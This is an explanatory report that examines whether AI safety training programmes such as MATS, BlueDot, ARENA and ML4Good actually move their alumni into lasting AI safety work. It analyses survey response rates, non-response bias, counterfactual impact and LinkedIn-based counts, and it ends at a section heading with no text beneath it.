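# Do people trained for AI alignment research go on to do what their programmes intended?

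## What are AI safety training programmes meant to produce?

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes AI alignment research as the field that works to ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) benefits humans. Researchers in the field try to make AI systems do what people intend, understand what goes on inside them, test them for dangerous behaviour, and keep control of them if they still misbehave.

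AI safety is a broader term than AI alignment and also includes government policy and security. The field is small. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded and runs the research fellowship MATS, estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 people work in it full-time. Many of them entered through a field-building programme, which is a course, bootcamp, fellowship or mentorship scheme that aims to bring people into AI safety work. People who complete a programme are called its alumni.

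These programmes are recent. Until 2021, newcomers mostly spent months or years reading blog posts alone to work out who was doing what and why. EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, then ran an online seminar based on a reading list by the researcher Richard Ngo. The organisers expected about 50 applications for the summer 2021 round, but received more than 250 and accepted 168 people. The seminar grew into BlueDot Impact's courses, and a range of other programmes has developed around them.

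### The kinds of programme

Reading courses require the least of participants. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of its six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with an expert. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022. It says its aim is to help people start full-time work on AI safety and biosecurity, and it does not see itself as a school. Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and give out small grants.

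Bootcamps are short, residential and much more intense. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about 30 people to London for four to five weeks (October 5 to November 6 in its 2026 autumn round). Participants program in pairs, build and train a small language model, learn to test larger ones, and finish with a week-long research project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Its organisers' stated goals are to find good participants, teach them machine-learning engineering, connect them with the existing community, and speed up their move into AI safety.

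ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps meant to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks before deciding that bootcamps were the most cost-effective way to do this. When interviewing applicants, ML4Good therefore gives more weight to motivation and plans than to technical background. One track is technical and the other covers governance and strategy. Each bootcamp takes about 20 people and costs about €30,000 on average, or roughly €1,500 per participant. Tuition, lodging and meals are free, but participants mostly pay for their own travel.

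A mentored research fellowship is closer to an apprenticeship, and MATS is the most prominent one. Its stated purpose is to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. Each fellow does research under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from a nonprofit. According to Kidd, a typical cohort now has more than 100 fellows. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus $12,000 of computing time. The autumn round, which began the move to three cohorts a year, ran for 10 weeks at $5,000 a month. For the 12-week round that starts in January 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month. It also covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters continue into one, so for most people MATS lasts closer to a year than to three months.

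Part-time mentorship is available to people who cannot leave a degree or a job for three months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs mentees with experienced researchers for three-month remote projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week. It listed more than 130 projects for spring 2026. According to Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, the previous round had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. Kairos promises mentees a structured way to explore research and a piece of work to show employers, while mentors get practice in managing people. Its larger aim is to let the field absorb large amounts of talent quickly.

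Governance fellowships prepare people for policy work, as MATS does for technical work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) brings fellows to London for three months to carry out a research project of their choice and attend seminars and sessions with experts. Fellows in its summer 2026 round received £12,000. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* states that the programme aims to "accelerate or launch impactful careers in AI governance and policy", which covers both people already working in the field and people entering it.

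The programmes also prepare people for one another. BlueDot advertises its technical course as preparation for ARENA, SPAR and MATS. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. ARENA's organisers cite places at MATS among their alumni's successes. One person can easily complete four programmes, and all four can count her eventual job as their result.

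### The chain from applicant to lasting work

Whatever the format, designers rely on the same sequence of events. The right people apply, selectors admit them, and they learn something. Then an employer or funder gives them a post, they stay in the field, they do useful work, and they keep the aims that brought them in. Value drift, a change in what a person cares about over time, threatens the last of these steps, and programmes have usually stopped tracking participants by then.

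Losing a fifth of people at each of seven links means losing about four fifths overall. As an invented example, suppose 100 people would do well in the field, and 80% of those remaining get through each link. Then 80 apply, 64 get in, 51 learn what they need and 41 find a post. Some years later, 33 are still there, 26 of them do useful work, and 21 do it with the original aims intact. If 90% got through each link, 48 people would reach the end, compared with 8 if 70% did.

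This imaginary programme admitted 64 people and 41 found posts, so it could truthfully report on its website that 64% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety. Only 33% of them reach the end of the chain, which is the outcome everyone wanted. The published figure overstates that outcome by a factor of about two because it stops at the fourth link.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result if each rate describes the people who completed the previous step. It goes wrong when a rate comes from a different group. For example, people who have just won a competitive research job are probably more committed than the average member of an online community, so the community's drop-out rate would likely overstate how many of the new hires leave.

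Real figures exist for a few links. Of the 168 people EA Cambridge accepted in 2021, around 120 attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and 83 filled in the feedback form. Measured by attendance, about 29% were lost at the "learn" link, in a free course that people had competed to get into. The loss for the following year's course is unknown because BlueDot's staff could only guess who had done the reading or turned up.

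Programmes also lose capable people at admission. Kidd puts MATS's acceptance rate at about 15% and says that many of the people it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some of whom have already done AI safety research.

One reasonable objection to counting alumni is that they are not interchangeable. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in MATS's summer 2026 call for applications that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, that one case may outweigh dozens of ordinary placements. But his statement is a testimonial in an advertisement, and it rests on his own guess about what would have happened without MATS.

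### Five terms

Hobbhahn's claim is causal. Arguments about cause in this field go wrong mostly because people use one word for several things. The five terms below distinguish those things, and the examples are invented.

- The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If 60 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 45 of them would have done so anyway, the effect is 15 people.
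- A *selection effect* is a good outcome that comes from whom a programme admits and owes nothing to what it does for them. A fellowship that took only published safety researchers and then taught them nothing would still have an excellent placement rate.
- *Acceleration* means bringing someone into a role sooner than she would have reached it anyway, as when a physicist who would have switched fields in 2028 switches in 2026.
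- *Displacement* happens when an alumnus takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. He has a new job, the runner-up does not, and the field has gained nobody.
- *Capabilities work* is work whose main result is more able AI systems, as opposed to safer ones. An alumna who makes her employer's next model cheaper to train is doing capabilities work, however much she cares about safety.

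MATS has acknowledged the last two problems. In a post on criticisms of the field's rapid growth, it listed the concerns that programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs and that some of the people they encourage end up advancing AI capabilities, and it called these concerns real and important.

### Changing people's direction, or their speed

GovAI's aim to launch or accelerate careers covers two different outcomes. A programme launches a career if it puts someone on a path she would not otherwise have taken, and accelerates one if it moves her faster along a path she was already on. Both are worthwhile, but programmes differ in which one they offer.

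BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* lists three objectives for its early alignment course: to teach participants about alignment, to motivate them to work on it, and to help them find opportunities. Motivating participants is an attempt to change their direction, while helping them find opportunities mostly serves those who have already chosen to work on alignment. ML4Good talks of commitment and leans towards changing people's direction, although it too asks for applicants who have already taken a first step.

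MATS, by contrast, mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, according to Kidd, who does not claim that the programme is the sole cause of their being hired. He defends this emphasis on acceleration over "conversion" by arguing that researchers take a long time to train, many drop out on the way, and mentors are scarce. Mentors matter because much of the knowledge is hard to write down, so the training often has to be an apprenticeship. He therefore thinks MATS should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

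The people in Kidd's comparison are already trying to get in, so making them faster and better is about all a programme can do for them, and his position is coherent. It fits less well with how MATS advertises. In its summer 2026 call, MATS promises people from a wide range of backgrounds the support "necessary to make this transition happen". If the support is necessary, those people would not have made the move without it, which is a much stronger claim than Kidd's.

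The funders' case also depends on the direction people take. Asya, who works on the capacity-building team of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes what people there call the multiplier argument. According to this argument, you can nearly double your lifetime impact if you take a little time you would have spent on direct work and use it to get an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of her life. She notes that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade someone of similar talent. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS and BlueDot.

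Persuading someone to enter the field adds a whole career, while helping someone enter sooner adds only the time saved. If a career lasts 30 years and a fellowship brings someone in nine months early, a simple count makes one changed career worth 40 accelerated ones. Kidd could reply that fewer years matter, since he thinks that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) is near. If only the next five years of work matter, the ratio falls to about seven to one, and a programme that can accelerate many people for each one it could have converted may well achieve more by accelerating them. The value of acceleration therefore depends partly on a forecast about AI, which can't be checked by surveying alumni.

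Alumni surveys usually produce a single percentage. MATS, for instance, reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The three invented programmes below have 100 alumni each, and all three can report the same 75% two years after they ended.

| Invented programme | In the field after 24 months | The same people without the programme | What the programme added |
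|---|---|---|---|
| Changes people's direction | 75 | 15 | 60 people who would have done something else |
| Speeds people up | 75 | 75, each arriving nine months later | About 56 person-years of earlier work |
| Only picks winners | 75 | 75, arriving on the same dates | Nothing |

The percentage does not distinguish between these. It does not show a change of direction because it leaves out the third column. It does not show speed because the slower group has caught up by month 24, so even a perfect comparison of the two head counts would show no difference for a programme that had done exactly what its designers intended. Testing for speed requires dates, such as the time from application to first post, and testing for a change of direction requires some idea of what people would have chosen otherwise. None of these columns measures displacement, which depends on who else applied for the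 75 jobs.

BlueDot Impact made 342 offers for its 2022 course and later found 123 of those people (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety. Eighteen of them had been doing so before the course began. Another 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied and had tentative plans for getting there. The remaining 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot's staff believe that most of them would not be in AI safety today without the course.

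## Where do alumni go?

BlueDot's count of its 2022 cohort starts from everyone who received an offer, whereas most programmes count only the people who answered a survey. Some programmes publish a percentage without explaining where it came from.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the public claims of 17 programmes. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The highest figures appeared in advertising. LASR Labs, a research programme with cohorts of 12 to 16 people, states in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which leads mostly to governance work, gives a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land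 "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted.

The Talos figure is the most useful of these because Talos gives the numbers behind it, 58 of 83, so readers can see that 25 people are unaccounted for. MATS and ARENA have published full reports on their results, but LASR and Talos have not. Thomas-Walters notes that the MATS and ARENA figures are more modest and come with caveats.

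### The MATS survey of 2024

The most detailed published survey is already two years old. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) reports MATS's survey of alumni from its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS contacted them in early to mid 2024, when the most recent alumni had been out of the programme for well under a year and the earliest for about two years. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%.

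Of those 72, 49% (35 people) described their current work as a job or internship in AI alignment or control, where control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Another 29% (21 people) were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines the first two groups.

The two groups are in different positions, because independent researchers have no employer and usually live on grants. One respondent called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had spent years applying for any safety post that fitted their constraints, had found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt the point of it. Of all respondents, 39% said job recommendations would help them. Some of the 21 independent researchers surely chose to be independent, but others were probably between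 jobs.

"Job or internship" is a loose category too, since it counts a three-month internship the same as a permanent post. About 39 respondents had got past a first interview for a job since MATS, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, which makes 25 people at most. At least ten of the 35 must therefore have come to their current work by another route. MATS quotes a co-founder of a safety company, a first-year graduate student and a doctoral student who had returned to their old university with an idea from the programme. It also quotes a postdoctoral researcher whom a strict count would exclude, because this person works on unrelated topics and thinks about alignment more or less in the evenings and at weekends.

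Publications are poor evidence of where alumni go. Among respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's informal discussion takes place. But the question covered work published during MATS as well as after it, so the figure would include a fellow who published during the programme and then left the field.

MATS first put the capabilities figure at 7%, or five people, but later corrected it to one person in 72. Two of the five had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey's scope, and two more had replied in September 2024, after the cut-off for the statistics. Adding the two late replies would give 3 in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS rightly argues that this would mislead, because it would leave out several other alumni who also replied late.

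The three people's jobs are more informative than the percentage. According to MATS, one worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and one was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to help AI safety. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model.) Someone else might well have put the incubator job in a different category. The 1.4% also doesn't show how many alumni had joined frontier AI companies, since those on safety teams there generally chose "alignment/control".

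### What the missing half could change

More than half of the alumni did not reply, so the survey could have a large non-response bias, which is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

The 72 alumni who replied were 46% of the total, which implies that there were about 157 alumni and that about 85 did not reply. Among those who replied, 56 (the published 78%) were doing safety work. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the 85 were doing safety work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

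In general, if *q* is the share of non-respondents who were doing safety work, the share for all alumni is 0.36 + 0.54*q*.

| Non-respondents doing safety work | All 157 alumni doing safety work |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The bottom row but one is what a reader silently assumes on taking 78% as the figure for MATS alumni in general.

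Neither extreme is likely. The 36% figure is right only if all 85 people who didn't answer the survey left alignment research. They had beaten strong competition for a place and spent months on the work, and nearly four fifths of the classmates who did answer stayed. People also ignore surveys because they have changed email address or are busy at work, and that work may be in AI safety.

The true figure could be 90% only if all 85 alumni who didn't reply were in the field, which is also hard to believe, since some of those who did reply were not. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to help MATS with its report, and those who tried and failed to find a post may not want to report it. So the true figure was probably somewhat below 78%. If between half and three quarters of the alumni who didn't reply were doing safety work, it was between 63% and 76%. But that range rests on a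 guess about *q*, which the survey contains no information about.

MATS could have found out where its alumni work without surveying them again. When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier companies, MATS replied that its survey data were incomplete but that alumni's employers were usually public knowledge. It said it was looking up each person and would share the results separately.

### Five months after an extension

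MATS followed a smaller group more closely. After the main programme of winter 2023–24, 50 fellows applied to continue their research in an extension from April 1 to July 25, 2024, and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan, so those accepted were already doing well. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed or interviewed 18 of the 36.

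Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. Four more (22%) were doing some safety-related work. Three (17%) had no job.

The success rate for the same 18 people depends heavily on what counts as success. It is 83% if we count anyone who did some safety work, 61% if we count only full-time safety work, and 6%, or one person, if we count only posts at technical safety organisations. The 6% comes from the retrospective's summary. Its main text puts about 17% at "established orgs", and the two figures may use different definitions. Six people were doing independent research and four were pursuing a PhD. By subtraction, at least seven of the eleven full-time safety researchers belonged to one of those two groups.

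MATS did not reach 18 of the 36 people, so the share of all 36 working full-time on safety was somewhere between 31%, if none of those 18 were, and 81%, if all of them were.

For the follow-up, unlike the larger survey, MATS had also asked people about their plans. Sixteen fellows, mostly based in London, had filled in a form near the end of the extension. About 43% named a job at an existing safety organisation as their first choice, and their median confidence in their plans was 6.5 out of 10. Most fellows hoped for a post at a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone carrying out that plan. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety, and at least one fellow who had hoped to join one was unemployed. Two people started or continued a PhD, which had been their first choice. Also as planned, one got a job at a safety organisation and one co-founded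 a new organisation, Decode Research. MATS concludes that exact matches between plan and outcome were relatively rare.

This was partly due to the job market. Fellows worried about the small number of posts, about visas, and about employers advertising for people with three to five years of engineering experience. But MATS also considers the three unemployed alumni partly its own failure, because it had given people little help with backup plans.

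The 17% is three people counted once, five months after a programme, so it is not an unemployment rate for MATS alumni. Some of the three will have found work by the following spring. A headline figure of 83% for this group would have been accurate, but it would not have shown prospective fellows that the most likely next step was independent research.

### The claim of 80%

More recently, MATS stated in its call for applications to the cohort before summer 2026 that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. It added that more than 200 are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and other organisations. About 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

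In one version of its summer 2026 call, MATS again limits the 80% figure to people who graduated before 2025, but in the version on the Effective Altruism Forum it claims, with no cut-off, that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The difference matters because the most recent graduates have had the least time to find a job, and some are still in an extension. MATS's other figure, 75%, covers everyone who finished before 2026 and so includes an extra year of newer graduates. It is five points lower, as one would expect if newer graduates were still looking for work, though a stricter definition or departures among older alumni would produce the same drop.

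MATS doesn't explain in any of these calls how it arrived at its number. If it looked people up, as it had said it would, non-response is no longer the problem, but someone still had to decide which jobs count. "AI safety/security" is a broader label than the 2024 survey's "alignment/control", and it includes governance and security staff who don't fit well under the older one.

The 80% and the 78% describe different people at different times, so neither confirms the other. If the 80% also held for the first four cohorts, the formula above gives *q* = 81%, so the people who ignored the survey would have had to do slightly better than those who answered it. This is possible, since they had had at least another year to find work by the time of the 80% figure. It would also mean that non-response had not inflated the 2024 figure, but a line in an advertisement is too little evidence for such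 a convenient conclusion.

Outsiders could most easily check the part of the claim about the 200 people at named organisations. MATS could settle it by publishing a head count for each employer, without naming anyone.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 of the roughly 450 people who had been through the programme by then replied (about 27%). An unsigned web page written to help MATS improve its admissions gives results for 106 of the respondents. According to the page, the survey was opt-in and "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni".

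The results also need care because the table's figures are hard to read as shares of employment. Among the 18 respondents whose latest cohort was 8.1, it has 94% at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which would mean that nearly everybody had two employers. The same problem appears across the table. Weighted by the number of respondents, the two columns average about 95% and 81%. No other source puts anything like four fifths of MATS alumni at frontier companies. Perhaps the coding counted a mentor's employer or some looser affiliation, or put one employer in both columns. The text beside the table doesn't match it either, because it puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+" when the lowest value in that column is 83%.

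The survey was also too early to show where some respondents would go. MATS ran its tenth cohort in summer 2026, so at two cohorts a year its eighth ran in summer 2025, when the survey went out. For 33 of the 106 respondents, the latest cohort was 8.0 or 8.1, so many of them were probably still in the programme or had only just left. The author suggests treating the survey as evidence about the upper bound of what MATS achieves, but an upper bound of 95% is compatible with almost any true rate.

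Better figures may exist. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. He added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never published them.

### Counting from LinkedIn

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than surveys. He collected the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. Of these participants, 218 were from MATS, 118 were from GovAI, and the rest were from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. He found that around 80% were working in AI safety, mostly in non-profits, and estimated that about 30 were at frontier companies outside the safety teams.

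Clay reached the 80% figure by using AI tools to extract the data and then judging for himself whether each person's work counted. Two readers were surprised that the share was so high, and one asked for his definition. Clay replied that he had no formal one and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the figure as directional, expects it to be roughly right, and says he may revisit it more rigorously.

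The dataset's exact age is uncertain, but it dates from summer 2024 at the earliest. Clay built it during a summer project before he published his post, and he found 218 MATS participants. MATS had only about 157 current and former participants in summer 2023, so the January 2024 date that Thomas-Walters gives for the post cannot be right.

His method misses anyone who does not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and the published totals roughly indicate how many people that is. If he was working in 2025, when about 450 people had been through MATS, he found a little under half of them. He found 84 people from ERA, while ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now gives a total of 200 or more. He found 62 from Talos, compared with the 83 in its donation appeal. These totals date from different times, so the true coverage could be somewhat better.

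Missing profiles can leave as much uncertainty as missing survey replies. If 80% of the 218 MATS people were in the field and nothing is known about the other 230 or so, the share for the whole group lies between 39% and 90%, almost the same range as before. The direction of the bias is harder to guess. Someone who left for a law firm has little reason to list an AI safety fellowship, which would make the 80% too high. But a prestigious fellowship looks good on any profile, and some committed safety researchers don't bother with LinkedIn.

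Clay also included current participants but does not say whether he counted them as working in AI safety. If he did, a fellowship with a large current class would score highly before anyone had graduated.

He is somewhat reassured that his result matches MATS's own. The match is some evidence that the result is right, because alumni who never answer surveys may still have LinkedIn pages. It would be stronger evidence if the two counts used the same definition and if both didn't easily miss people who have lost touch with the field.

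The dataset is most reliable on movement between programmes, because measuring this requires no judgement about what AI safety work is. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
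| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

(The full list of nine adds up to 665, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships.)

MATS tends to come at the end of a sequence of fellowships and ERA nearer the beginning. The most common pairings were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA, with 13 people each. Clay thinks it is inefficient that more than a tenth of people who finish a supposedly late-stage fellowship then do another. One reader disagreed, because a fellowship pays for a career change and supplies a mentor, and some people may need six months of this rather than three. Both could be right about different people. A second fellowship makes sense for someone who has trained in machine learning and wants to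 learn policy, but others may take one only because they have no job offer. In either case, counting fellows as people "in AI safety" means treating a temporary stage as a career outcome.

Clay also infers from the 12.4% that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of programmes. This inference is weaker because, as he notes, people are less likely to list junior and less competitive programmes on LinkedIn, and those are the ones they would have done first.

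### Bootcamps ask early

ARENA bases its reports on surveys that participants complete shortly before the course starts and on its last day. In the latest round, which ended on June 26, 2026, all 26 people who finished replied. Surveying participants before they leave lets ARENA hear from everyone, but it also means their answers are mostly about what they intend to do.

| Round | Participants | Confirmed post or offer | In a hiring process, applying, or planning to apply | Neither |
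|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 4 | 23, one of whom also had an offer | 1 |
| ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6 | 19 | 1 |

Across the three rounds, ten of 82 participants (12%) left with a confirmed post or offer. All six offers in the 2026 summer round predated the course. Eight of that round's 26 participants had also come from AI safety work or another fellowship, so a survey next year could find eight people in the field who were already there before the course.

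Of the 19 people in that round without a post, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying and five planned to apply later. Two of the six had got into their hiring process because they were at ARENA or at LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, whose office hosts the course. ARENA counts these two as placements that would not have happened otherwise, but neither had been hired by the last day of the course.

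People easily form intentions like these at the end of a month they enjoyed. In the summer round, participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 out of 10 before the course to 8.7 after it. Only about half of the MATS extension fellows were fairly sure of their plans, and few ended up where they had planned. That is a reason to be cautious about the plans of the 70 ARENA participants who were applying or about to apply.

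When the autumn 2025 round finished a year ago, ARENA recorded 23 of its 27 participants as applying for full-time technical safety roles or planning to. It should be possible by now to find out how many got such roles, and the group is small enough to contact individually. The two later reports each include a new last-day survey but no follow-up of earlier rounds. ARENA expects a fuller picture of the latest cohort to emerge over the coming months.

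Other programmes publish alumni names. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows with their employers, including RAND, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. It gives no placement rate. In an earlier post about what its former fellows were doing, ERA said such profiles were meant to help applicants judge their fit and were not proof of impact. Lists also go out of date: ERA's current one has an alumna at GovAI, while a longer profile of her on the same page has her at Microsoft.

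ML4Good's call for its spring 2026 bootcamps lists some places its alumni have gone, including the European Commission, the UK's AI institute and MATS. MATS is a reasonable next step after such a short course, though it is further training rather than a job.

ML4Good's staff have since said that Thomas-Walters's audit prompted them to publish an impact assessment they had previously used only in a funding application. They had settled on their outcome measures before surveying alumni, published the response rate and the full cost per outcome, and tried to extrapolate to the people who did not reply. Extrapolating requires estimating *q* and justifying the estimate, which MATS did not attempt in 2024. The assessment does not compare alumni with rejected applicants, but ML4Good's staff say they will aim to include that comparison for their next cohort.

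## Would they have done the same work without the programme?

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the alumnus would not have got there anyway and the post would not have gone to someone equally good. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants, as ML4Good plans to do, would address only the first condition.

The losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose that 100 alumni have posts in AI safety and 60 of them would have found their way in without help. That leaves 40. If employers had an equally good candidate in reserve for 30 of those 40 posts, the programme has added ten people to the field, though it can truthfully advertise 100. (A head count like this also leaves out alumni who arrived sooner, or who became better researchers than they would have been.)

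Almost all the published evidence concerns the first condition, and most of it consists of alumni's own opinions.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

The application form for BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. These answers were better evidence than opinions because people gave them before the course started. Staff used them to identify the 18 people who were already working on AI safety. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and the course cost about £440 per student.

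Two years later, staff checked the LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts of all 342 for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent a survey in January 2024. The count of 123 people in the field comes from the search and the survey combined. BlueDot gives this as 37% of the cohort, but 123 divided by 342 is 36%. Looking everyone up largely avoids the non-response bias in the MATS survey, though BlueDot still had to decide whose work counted.

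Staff used the applications to judge how many of the 105 newcomers owed their careers to the course. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career and had either intended to do something else or done no career planning. Staff compared what these people wrote in January 2022 with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and attributed most of the 20 moves to the course. The conclusion of the same post, however, credits the course with all 20.

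A plan that someone wrote down before the course is much better evidence than their memory of it two years later. The written plans show that these 20 people changed direction, but not that the course caused the change. They were already at least curious about AI alignment when they applied, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when a great many people began to take AI seriously for the first time. Some of the 20 might have moved into AI safety that winter even if they hadn't taken the course in the spring. Their survey answers help only a little, because the organisation that taught them was asking them to guess what they would have done without the course.

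It would also help to know how many applicants had no interest in an AI safety career at the start, but BlueDot doesn't give that total. If there were 40, half of them changed direction within two years, which would be remarkable. If there were 200, one in ten did, which might be normal for curious people in those two years. BlueDot also doesn't say how many applicants already had tentative plans to enter the field, only that 85 of them did. Some of the 219 people still outside the field in 2024 must have had the same hopes. A few may even have gone elsewhere because of the course, and a full estimate of its effect would subtract them.

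The course could be excellent value even if BlueDot's estimate is several times too high. If all 342 people took up their places, the course cost about £150,000. That is £7,500 for each changed career if BlueDot is right about all 20, and about £13,700 if "most" means 11. If the true number is only two, each one cost £75,000, which many funders would still pay for a good researcher.

BlueDot claims that it accelerated the careers of the other 85. In their survey answers, they describe finding suitable roles sooner and doing better in them, but BlueDot doesn't report how much sooner, so the total time saved can't be calculated. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. "Never" seems too strong, because BlueDot turned away 108 applicants for that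 course and could have looked them up in the same way for comparison.

### What alumni believe

MATS asked its alumni about this in its 2024 survey, which just under half of them answered. According to MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the figure is presumably 78% of that group, or about 38 people.

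Pooling "possibly" with "probably" makes the figure hard to use. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the paper depended on MATS can reasonably tick "possibly". If all 38 people meant that, MATS was responsible for about eight publications, or about 30 if they all meant a four-in-five chance.

Even if all 38 people are right about their papers, they could still have ended up in AI safety without MATS. The programme gives people a mentor and several months to do research, so the particular paper they write there would often not exist otherwise, but they might have written a different one.

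The survey provides less evidence about speed, which Kidd describes as the main point of the programme. Of the alumni, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said that it had made the publication's quality "much higher". The figures for speed look low for a programme built around acceleration, but alumni who thought their paper would never have existed without MATS had no reason to say it came early. The figures also cover only publications, and MATS did not report how much sooner people had found jobs.

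MATS asked people who had got past a first job interview whether the programme had helped. Only 8% said it had not, while 49% credited it with better research or technical skills and 38% with credentials that an employer could recognise.

MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had made anything worse, which few programmes do. Many said no. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and put the chance that this was a good thing at under 70%. Another alumnus felt they had no place in the AI safety community after the programme, and became less involved. An estimate of the programme's counterfactual effect should subtract cases like this last one, but nobody has counted them.

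MATS was paying $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and the most debated number in the survey is the 30% of respondents who said they would have come for nothing. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most important finding in the report. She argues that people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the programme.

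The 30% figure shows that the stipend made no difference to whether those people came to MATS. It is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that they would have done the same work without the programme. They badly wanted to do MATS, but that might be because they could see no other way into the field. Plenty of students pay large sums to attend medical school, which doesn't mean they would have become doctors without it. When alumni rated the parts of the programme, 72% described mentorship as the most valuable part or a significant part of the value, and 82% said the same of their peers. A motivated person working alone on savings would have had neither. Kidd adds that the strongest applicants would take a full-time job over MATS if they had an offer, so their presence suggests that they had no such offer at the time. That's reasonable, but they might have had one six months later.

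Thomas-Walters's suspicion doesn't depend on the 30% figure, because MATS chooses people who are already good and already interested, and such people often succeed. The alumni who seem to know most about what they would have done otherwise tend to say that their programme sped them up. Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, said that something like his research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker who did GovAI's fellowship, says in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the essay in which Asya sets out the multiplier argument, that he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually, but that the fellowship and a grant made him useful much faster.

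### Sharing out the credit

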